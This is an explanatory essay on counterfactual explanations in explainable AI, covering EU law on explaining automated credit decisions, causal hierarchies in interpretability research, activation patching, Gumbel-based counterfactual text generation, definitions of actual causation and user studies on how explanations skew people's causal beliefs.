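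They also analysed a doctor's decision whether to perform a biopsy. On their own, similar cases, including counterfactual ones, revealed more about the disease than LIME or SHAP scores did, but far less than the patient's full data.

The framework usefully requires researchers to state what decision an explanation is for and what counts as success. It fits loan officers better than people who want to contest a decision. To use it for contesting decisions, somebody would first have to define when a complaint is justified, and the parties often disagree about that.

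### What European law requires

EU law fixes the purpose of some explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

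The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. When a decision is fully automated, the explanation's main purpose is to let the person express their view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

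The Court also held that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The ruling permits such an explanation but doesn't require one. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly describes it as something that "could" be appropriate.

The judgment leaves open which variations a company should describe. For the refused loan, "an income above 36.5" correctly describes one variation. But the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. An explanation that mentioned only income would probably not meet this requirement, because it would leave out the lender's use of age. Advice on how to get the loan is therefore a risky substitute for the explanation the GDPR requires.

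A lender might object that citing the record at 33 would expose another customer, or that its method is a trade secret. The Court held that the lender must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right, described in Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People can ask for this explanation when the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The organisation that uses the system, here the lender, must provide the explanation, and the system's provider must supply the instructions the lender needs to do so. Because the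 right concerns the system's role in a decision, it appears to cover cases where a loan officer makes the final choice. It doesn't specifically require a counterfactual explanation.

It is less clear when lenders have to comply. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cobalt, in its own *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists credit assessment among the uses whose high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation may already apply. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the provider's duty to supply instructions, so a lender who receives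 a request before December 2027 could dispute its duty to explain the decision or lack the information to do so.

### Pluralism, and explanations that pass too easily

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, concludes from the variety of purposes that there are several kinds of explanation, none of which can replace the others. Each has its own standard:

- Diagnostic explanations identify what in the model produced an output, and have to be accurate.
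- Expectation explanations describe the model's general regularities, and have to hold across cases.
- Explication explanations make an output understandable, and succeed if the recipient understands it.
- Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting, such as letting software decide on small loans.

Critics object that theories that tie explanation to its context are too liberal. If an explanation only has to satisfy its recipient, a false one may qualify. The lender could falsely tell the applicant that it refuses everyone who has changed jobs recently, and the applicant might understand this and feel fairly treated. The random highlighting in the deception experiment raises the same problem in a milder form. It improved people's decisions by 7 points, so its behavioural value was high, but it explains nothing about the model.

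Yao answers that the kinds of explanation depend on one another, so an explanation that aims to be understandable must still rest on an accurate diagnosis. Freiesleben separates the two requirements more sharply. What counts as an explanation depends on the target, and the recipient's situation only helps to select a good one from those that qualify. On this view, the story about changing jobs does not count as an explanation, even if it is helpful. Freiesleben and König also distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. They argue that an explanation should help people decide whether to trust a model rather than persuade them to trust it.

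This two-step standard seems right. Counterfactual queries make the first step easier to apply, because anyone who can run the lender's model can check a claim about a changed input.

The standard still lets a lender choose a convenient purpose. Telling the 23-year-old to earn more is accurate, easy to understand and helpful for getting a loan, but it leaves out age. The recipient should therefore be able to state the purpose. The Court's ruling partly protects people who don't know what to ask for, because it ties the explanation to contesting the decision.

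## When the answers support causal claims

"The lender refused you because you are 23" and "this attention head makes the model answer Mary" are both causal claims. An explanation can suit its purpose and still contain an unsupported causal claim. The causal claims that a what-if answer supports depend on what somebody actually changed and on whether the claims are about the model or the world.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

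Joshi and colleagues think that researchers who study the internals of language models often make claims one or two levels higher on Pearl's hierarchy than their evidence supports. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

At the level of association, researchers record the model's activations on many prompts and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model refuses. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. At the level of intervention, researchers overwrite the activations and see whether the refusal rate changes. A change shows that these activations can affect refusals on the tested prompts, but not that they are the only mechanism or that the effect would extend to a new jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into complying). At the level of counterfactuals, researchers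 take a single occasion when a jailbreak worked and ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse.

The gap between the first two levels can be large. Probes can read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERT predicted words almost as well after researchers removed the information that such probes use.

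They compare what researchers want to claim with what three common methods show:

| Method | Desired claim | What the evidence shows | Level of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features match a unique set of concepts | A few active features at a time can reconstruct the activations | Association |
| Automatic descriptions of features | The feature stands for the concept described | The description predicts which texts activate the feature | Association |
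| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

They place all three desired claims at the counterfactual level.

Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common such gaps are. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% were worded above the level of the method. Language models did most of the rating and agreed with one another only moderately. The result also depends on the rating rules, which counted "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual language. A more lenient reading of conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures how easily readers could misunderstand the papers and isn't evidence against the findings themselves.

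Most of the gaps were a single level, typically a patching experiment described in counterfactual language. These count as overclaiming only if patching falls short of the counterfactual level. The two-level gaps, such as a probe's success reported as "the model encodes this", give a safer estimate of overclaiming, at 12% of the claims.

### Patching when nothing is random

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. The first infers the background factors from what happened, the second makes the change, and the third works out the result with the same background factors. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step properly.

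Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have answered if its fifth layer had produced the activation it produces for "The Colosseum is in". A researcher can copy that activation into the run, but they argue that the result is still only interventional evidence, because the researcher has no model of the hidden factors behind the original run.

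But a deterministic network with a fixed input has no hidden factors. Karimi describes the background variables of such a network as the properties of the input, plus any randomness from outside. The researcher knows the input. If there is no randomness, running the network again with one activation replaced gives exactly what it would have output on that occasion:

$$P\big(Y_{m \leftarrow m'} = y \mid x_0, y_0\big) = P\big(Y = y \mid x_0, do(m = m')\big).$$

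Here $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the original input and output. Both sides are 1 if the patched network outputs $y$ and 0 otherwise. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactuals coincide as a research topic, and this seems to be a clear case where they do.

Their objection is stronger when a paper reports only averages. Suppose a model refuses 60% of a set of prompts, and an ablation lowers this to 50%. The ablation may have stopped refusals on 10% of all the prompts and changed nothing else. Or it may have stopped them on 50% and caused new refusals on another 40%. The model might therefore still refuse anywhere from 17% to 83% of the prompts it refused at first. Researchers who kept the result for each prompt can count how many of those it still refuses.

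An exact counterfactual also doesn't justify calling a circuit "the circuit", because another circuit might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues accept that a uniqueness claim can fail even when the evidence is at the right level, because the evidence leaves alternatives open. Similarly, the Eiffel Tower patch wouldn't show that the fifth layer stores locations in general.

### When the output is random

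Language models often sample each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. In that case, the output of the original run depended partly on unobserved random draws.

Suppose a model outputs A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, and an intervention lowers the probability of A to 0.5. The model has just output A. Would it still have done so after the intervention? Let $q$ be the probability that the original and the altered model both output A on the same draw. It can't exceed 0.5, because the altered model outputs A only half the time. It can't be below 0.1 either, because 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1. Therefore

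$$\frac{0.1}{0.6} \;\leq\; P(\text{still A} \mid \text{A}) = \frac{q}{0.6} \;\leq\; \frac{0.5}{0.6},$$

which is a range from 0.17 to 0.83.

When the original model outputs A, the probability that the altered model would also have output A depends on how the software uses its random draws. Suppose it draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and the original model outputs A if $u$ is below 0.6. If the altered model uses the same draw and outputs A when $u$ is below 0.5, the probability is 0.83. If it instead outputs A when $u$ is at least 0.5, only draws between 0.5 and 0.6 give A both times, and the probability is 0.17. If the altered model uses a fresh draw, the probability is 0.5. In all three cases, the original model outputs A 60% of the time and the altered model 50% of the time, so someone who sees only outputs can't tell which case is right, however many samples they take.

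Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, choose one way of linking the draws. A language model gives each token $v$ a score $\ell(v)$. Their sampler adds a random number $U(v)$ to each score, drawn from a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and outputs the token with the highest total:

$$w = \arg\max_v \big[\ell(v) + U(v)\big].$$

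Adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's logit, then choosing the token with the highest total, reproduces the model's usual probabilities. To find out how an existing sentence would have read if an altered model had written it, researchers first draw random numbers that would have made the original model choose each token of the sentence. They then give the same numbers to the altered model.

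With only two tokens, this method gives the highest possible answer, 0.83. With three, it can disagree sharply with the method that uses a single number $u$. Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities as follows, and the model had output A:

| | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With Gumbel noise, the output certainly stays A, because C's probability hasn't risen relative to A's and B's has fallen. With a single $u$ and the tokens in the order shown, A came from a draw between 0.5 and 0.75. After the intervention, A covers the range from 0.2 to 0.6, so the output stays A with probability 0.4 and otherwise becomes C. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that data can't show which version is right. They defend theirs as simple and cite precedent in research on human choices.

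They used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit changed GPT2-XL's weights so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They had the original model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, then generated the counterfactual versions of those continuations under the edited model. Few of the sentences were related to the Louvre, yet the text changed by about 10–15%. Steering and instruction tuning, which they tested on another model, changed the text more.

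They also examined 75 sentences that did mention the Louvre and Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed. A sentence in which Bernard le Gendre established the museum in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian established it in 1108.

The 45.4% figure is not the rate at which the edited model produces "Paris", because choosing sentences in which the original model produced "Paris" also selects random numbers that favoured it, just as seeing A once raised the chance of A from 0.5 to 0.83. This effect is small wherever the original model was almost certain to produce "Paris". The pope may be a result of the museum's move to Rome rather than a separate side effect, since a pope is a more likely founder of a museum there. Ravfogel and colleagues mention both side effects and such associations as possible reasons for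 the extra changes.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the sampler as part of the causal model and reuses the random numbers from the original run, so it doesn't have to infer them. A developer who saves these numbers can therefore give a definite answer about that software. Someone who has only the text must assume how the sampler works.

### Two causes that are each enough

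Even when every what-if answer is exact, testing one change at a time can miss the causes. Suppose a model computes

$$f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$$

and receives the input $(1, 1)$. Its output is 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 changes nothing, and neither does setting $x_2$ to 0, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Someone who stopped after the single tests would conclude that neither feature matters.

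The careless lender's two copies of the record at 33 follow the same pattern. The model still refuses the applicant earning 35 if only one copy is deleted, but approves the applicant if both are, because the nearest income is then 40.

Backup components inside a network give the same test results for a different reason. Let $m$ be a main component and $b$ a backup that switches on only when the main one fails:

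$$m = x, \qquad b = x \text{ AND NOT } m, \qquad y = m \text{ OR } b.$$

If $x = 1$, the main component is on, the backup is off and the output is 1. Switching off the main component activates the backup, so the output doesn't change. Switching off the backup doesn't change the output either, because the backup was already off. Switching off one component at a time therefore can't distinguish this network, in which only the main component produced the output, from one in which both components are on all the time.

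### Actual causes

Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, developed a definition of an actual cause, meaning something that caused an outcome on a particular occasion. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, restates its most recent version. The values $X = x$ are an actual cause of $Y = y$ if:

- $X = x$ and $Y = y$ both happened.
- There is some set of other variables $W$, possibly empty, such that changing $X$ to other values $x'$ while holding $W$ at its actual values $w$ changes the outcome.
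- No smaller part of $X$ would do.

The second condition is

$$Y_{X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w} \neq y.$$

It solves the backup problem by holding the backup at its actual value, off. Switching off the main component then changes the output to 0, so the main component is an actual cause. The backup isn't, because switching it on would leave the output at 1. Researchers do the same calculation when they hold later components fixed to measure a component's direct effect.

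For the input $(1, 1)$ to the OR model, holding $x_2$ at its actual value keeps the output at 1 whatever the value of $x_1$. Only the pair of features counts as a cause, and each feature is part of that cause.

Beckers proposes a different definition, based on sufficiency. A set of values is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever happens to the other variables, except those that carry the effect. A value is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set and the alternative value couldn't have taken its place. In the OR model, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the output and $x_1 = 0$ doesn't, so $x_1 = 1$ is a cause by itself, as is $x_2 = 1$. The two definitions classify different things as causes, and they have different uses. The first identifies which values would have to change together to alter the outcome, while Beckers's identifies what was enough to produce it.

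Beckers illustrates the value of the second with a bank that approves a loan if

$$\text{income} + 5 \times \text{savings} > 225{,}000.$$

An applicant's savings are their initial deposit plus 30% of their income. Suppose an applicant has an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000. The deposit alone would have been enough for approval, because five times 50,000 is 250,000. The income alone would also have been enough, but an income of 200,000 would not. So on Beckers's definition, having an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of the approval. This is useful to know if the applicant is thinking of changing jobs and wants to spend the savings first.

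In another of Beckers's examples, Billy rejects every religious applicant, Cindy rejects every applicant who isn't religious, and the company hires only people whom neither rejects. If a religious applicant had not been religious, Cindy would have rejected them instead, so a test that changes only the applicant's religion finds no effect. But religion is an actual cause of the rejection, because the applicant would have got the job if they had not been religious and Cindy had still not rejected them. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives the same result. An auditor who tests only the final output of a system with several filters could therefore miss discrimination in each filter.

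Beckers also proves that if no input feature causes another, it makes no difference whether we hold the other features fixed or let them respond when we change one. The numbers typed into a model meet this condition, since anyone can set each one separately. What we hold fixed does matter for components inside a network and for people's circumstances, because these affect one another.

### What a counterfactual explanation leaves out

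Karimi cites critics who argue that counterfactual explanations lack a causal basis and can therefore be spurious or incomplete. Woodward's theory of causation helps separate these two criticisms. For Woodward, one variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed.

Counterfactual explanations can identify real rather than spurious causes when the claim is only about the model. If it is true that an income of 37 would have been approved, then changing that one input changes the output, so income is a cause of the model's decision. If an explanation changes several features, we can treat them together as one variable, which is then a cause.

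Some features in the group may not have contributed. For example, raising the applicant's income to 37 and changing their address would reverse the refusal even if the model ignored the address. Halpern and Pearl's third condition therefore requires that the group contain no unnecessary features.

The objection that these explanations are incomplete is harder to answer. A search for the smallest change may return only income, even though a change in age could also have reversed the decision. A dishonest lender could even keep race out of explanations without a rule that excludes it from the search, by choosing a distance measure that treats any change of race as larger than any change of income. Race would then never appear when some rise in income would also reverse the decision.

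An applicant who wants to contest a decision therefore needs a search that doesn't favor small changes. The search should also test combinations of features, because race might matter only together with income. With 12 features there are 4,095 possible combinations, and each feature may have many values. But an applicant who suspects that race mattered could begin with race alone and race paired with each other feature, which is only 12 combinations.

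### Whether an explanation needs the true causal model

Karimi makes the more ambitious claim that explaining AI requires the true causal model of the system. Karimi considers six questions, two each about the data, the model and a particular decision. The sixth is why the decision would have differed if the input had been different.

An answer counts as accurate and complete if it matches what the true structural causal model predicts. Under Karimi's sufficiency theorem, someone who has the true causal model can answer all six questions. Under the necessity theorem, a causal model with even one wrong equation, or the wrong distribution of background variables, gives a wrong answer to at least one of them.

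The first theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a correct answer. Karimi replies that the theorem's purpose is to set a standard. Statisticians similarly compare classifiers with the best one theoretically possible, even though they rarely know what it is.

The second theorem assumes that the six questions distinguish any two causal models, which is very close to its conclusion. Karimi defends this assumption for models that imply the same statistical dependencies but differ in the direction of at least one causal arrow, since an intervention can reveal the direction. The defense doesn't cover models with the same arrows but different equations.

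The assumption can fail. Suppose a fair coin that nobody sees decides whether a borrower repays. In one causal model the borrower repays on heads, and in another the borrower repays on tails. The two models have different equations but give the same answer to every question about borrowers and loans. We could repair the theorem by treating such models as equivalent, but then an explanation would no longer require the one true model.

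A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns all six questions together, while people usually ask only one. An applicant can learn that an income of 37 would have led to approval by having the lender's model run with that income, without knowing why people repay. Karimi warns in the proof that the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs may reflect a hidden common cause. Choosing the inputs and running the model avoids this problem, which arises when someone can only watch the model in use.

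The theorem applies better to questions about randomness and about the world. Two samplers can produce the same results under every intervention and still differ in what would have happened on a past occasion. Someone with the wrong causal model of the sampler would therefore get the sixth question wrong, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right model.

Karimi accepts that exact causal models are rarely available and that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose. For example, correlations may be enough to detect a bias, but advice on what to do needs at least a partial causal model. This weaker position seems right, and it doesn't depend on the theorems.

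### From the model to the world

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares counterfactuals in explainable AI with those in causal inference, which estimates the effects of things like medicines and advertising. Researchers in causal inference never see the same patient both with and without a treatment, so they usually have to estimate averages over groups. In explainable AI, a developer can run the model on one person's data, change the data, and run it again.

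The recorded income causes the prediction, as anyone can check by changing it, but the model learned its link between income and repayment from a correlation in the data. Separating these two relationships is more precise than classifying the relationships in explainable AI as correlations, as Shmueli and colleagues do.

A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose half of all applicants come from wealthy families. Of these, 80% have a high income, compared with 20% of the others. Applicants from wealthy families repay 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, whatever they earn. A perfectly trained model that sees only income predicts:

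$$P(\text{repay} \mid \text{high income}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$
$$P(\text{repay} \mid \text{low income}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

Changing the income from low to high raises an applicant's predicted chance of repayment by 24 percentage points, but giving them a pay rise doesn't change their actual chance of repaying.

For the change in the prediction to equal the effect on the outcome, at least the following must hold:

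- The model is accurate for the changed input as well as the original one. This is doubtful if few people in the training data resemble the changed input.
- No factor missing from the inputs affects both the feature and the outcome, as family wealth does here.
- The other inputs are not consequences of the feature. If higher earners save more, and saving is what makes people repay, a model that sees both may give income no effect, although a pay rise would help.
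- The other inputs are not consequences of the outcome, and neither is the feature itself. A high salary may lead people to buy expensive clothes, but buying the clothes won't raise their salary.

A good score on ordinary test data is evidence only for the first condition, and only for inputs like those in the test. In the example, adding family wealth to the inputs would solve the problem, because the model would then learn that income makes no difference. But with real data, nobody can be sure they have included every common cause. Changing how a feature is removed doesn't solve the problem, since independent and conditional draws both use the same trained model.

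Beckers gives an example in which a model relies on a perfect correlation. Everyone with savings above a million takes out a safety deposit box, and they all get loans. A model that predicts the bank's decisions could learn that anyone with a box gets a loan. But taking out a box wouldn't persuade the bank to lend. It would work only if the bank started using this model to make its decisions, and the applicant would then be gaming the model.

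### Race and sex as features

Changing the recorded race or sex and running the model again shows whether the change affects the model's output for that record. It is much less clear what it would mean to change a person's race. Someone of a different race might have grown up in another neighbourhood, gone to another school and earned a different income. "The same person, but of a different race" could mean that these things stay the same or that they change too. The two interpretations can give different answers, and no one could actually make either change.

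Shmueli and colleagues give the example of a defendant whom a model would have rated low-risk instead of high-risk if he had been white and over 30. This explanation describes the model. It doesn't show that race affects whether people reoffend, because the model may have learned from arrest records that partly reflect police behavior. It doesn't even show that race affected this prediction, since changing his age alone might have been enough to change the rating.

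In a separate recruitment example, their causal inference question is whether race affects a person's chance of getting a job interview. Researchers can study part of this by sending employers applications that are identical except for names that suggest different races. This resembles editing a model's input, with an employer in place of the model. It can show how employers respond to the race they perceive, but it leaves out any effect that race had on the applicant's education or earlier jobs.

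### People who read the model as the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people confuse the two. They asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive clothes and an office plant.

One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary.

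The group that saw explanations gave stronger recommendations than either of the others, but it didn't expect the factors to predict salary any better than the group that saw only the prediction did. So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought would raise a salary, not just what they thought went with a high one. The explanations made no significant difference for an advanced degree or for the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

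In a second experiment, half of the 271 participants read a note saying that correlation is not causation. For those who saw explanations, the note added that the explanations described correlations the AI had found, not what causes higher salaries. Explanations again led to stronger recommendations without the note, but with it, the recommendations were no stronger than those of people who had seen only the prediction.

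The experiments are good evidence that explanations like these can mislead people, but the overall effect in the first experiment was small. They are weaker evidence that the counterfactual form is the cause. Only the people who saw explanations learned that each factor alone would have reversed the prediction, and a different kind of explanation with the same information might have had the same effect. Tešić and Hahn also invented the explanations, and a real system would probably not change its prediction because of an office plant. The note may also work less well in practice, because participants saw it on its own page and again before they answered the questions, whereas a bank would be more likely to put it in small print.
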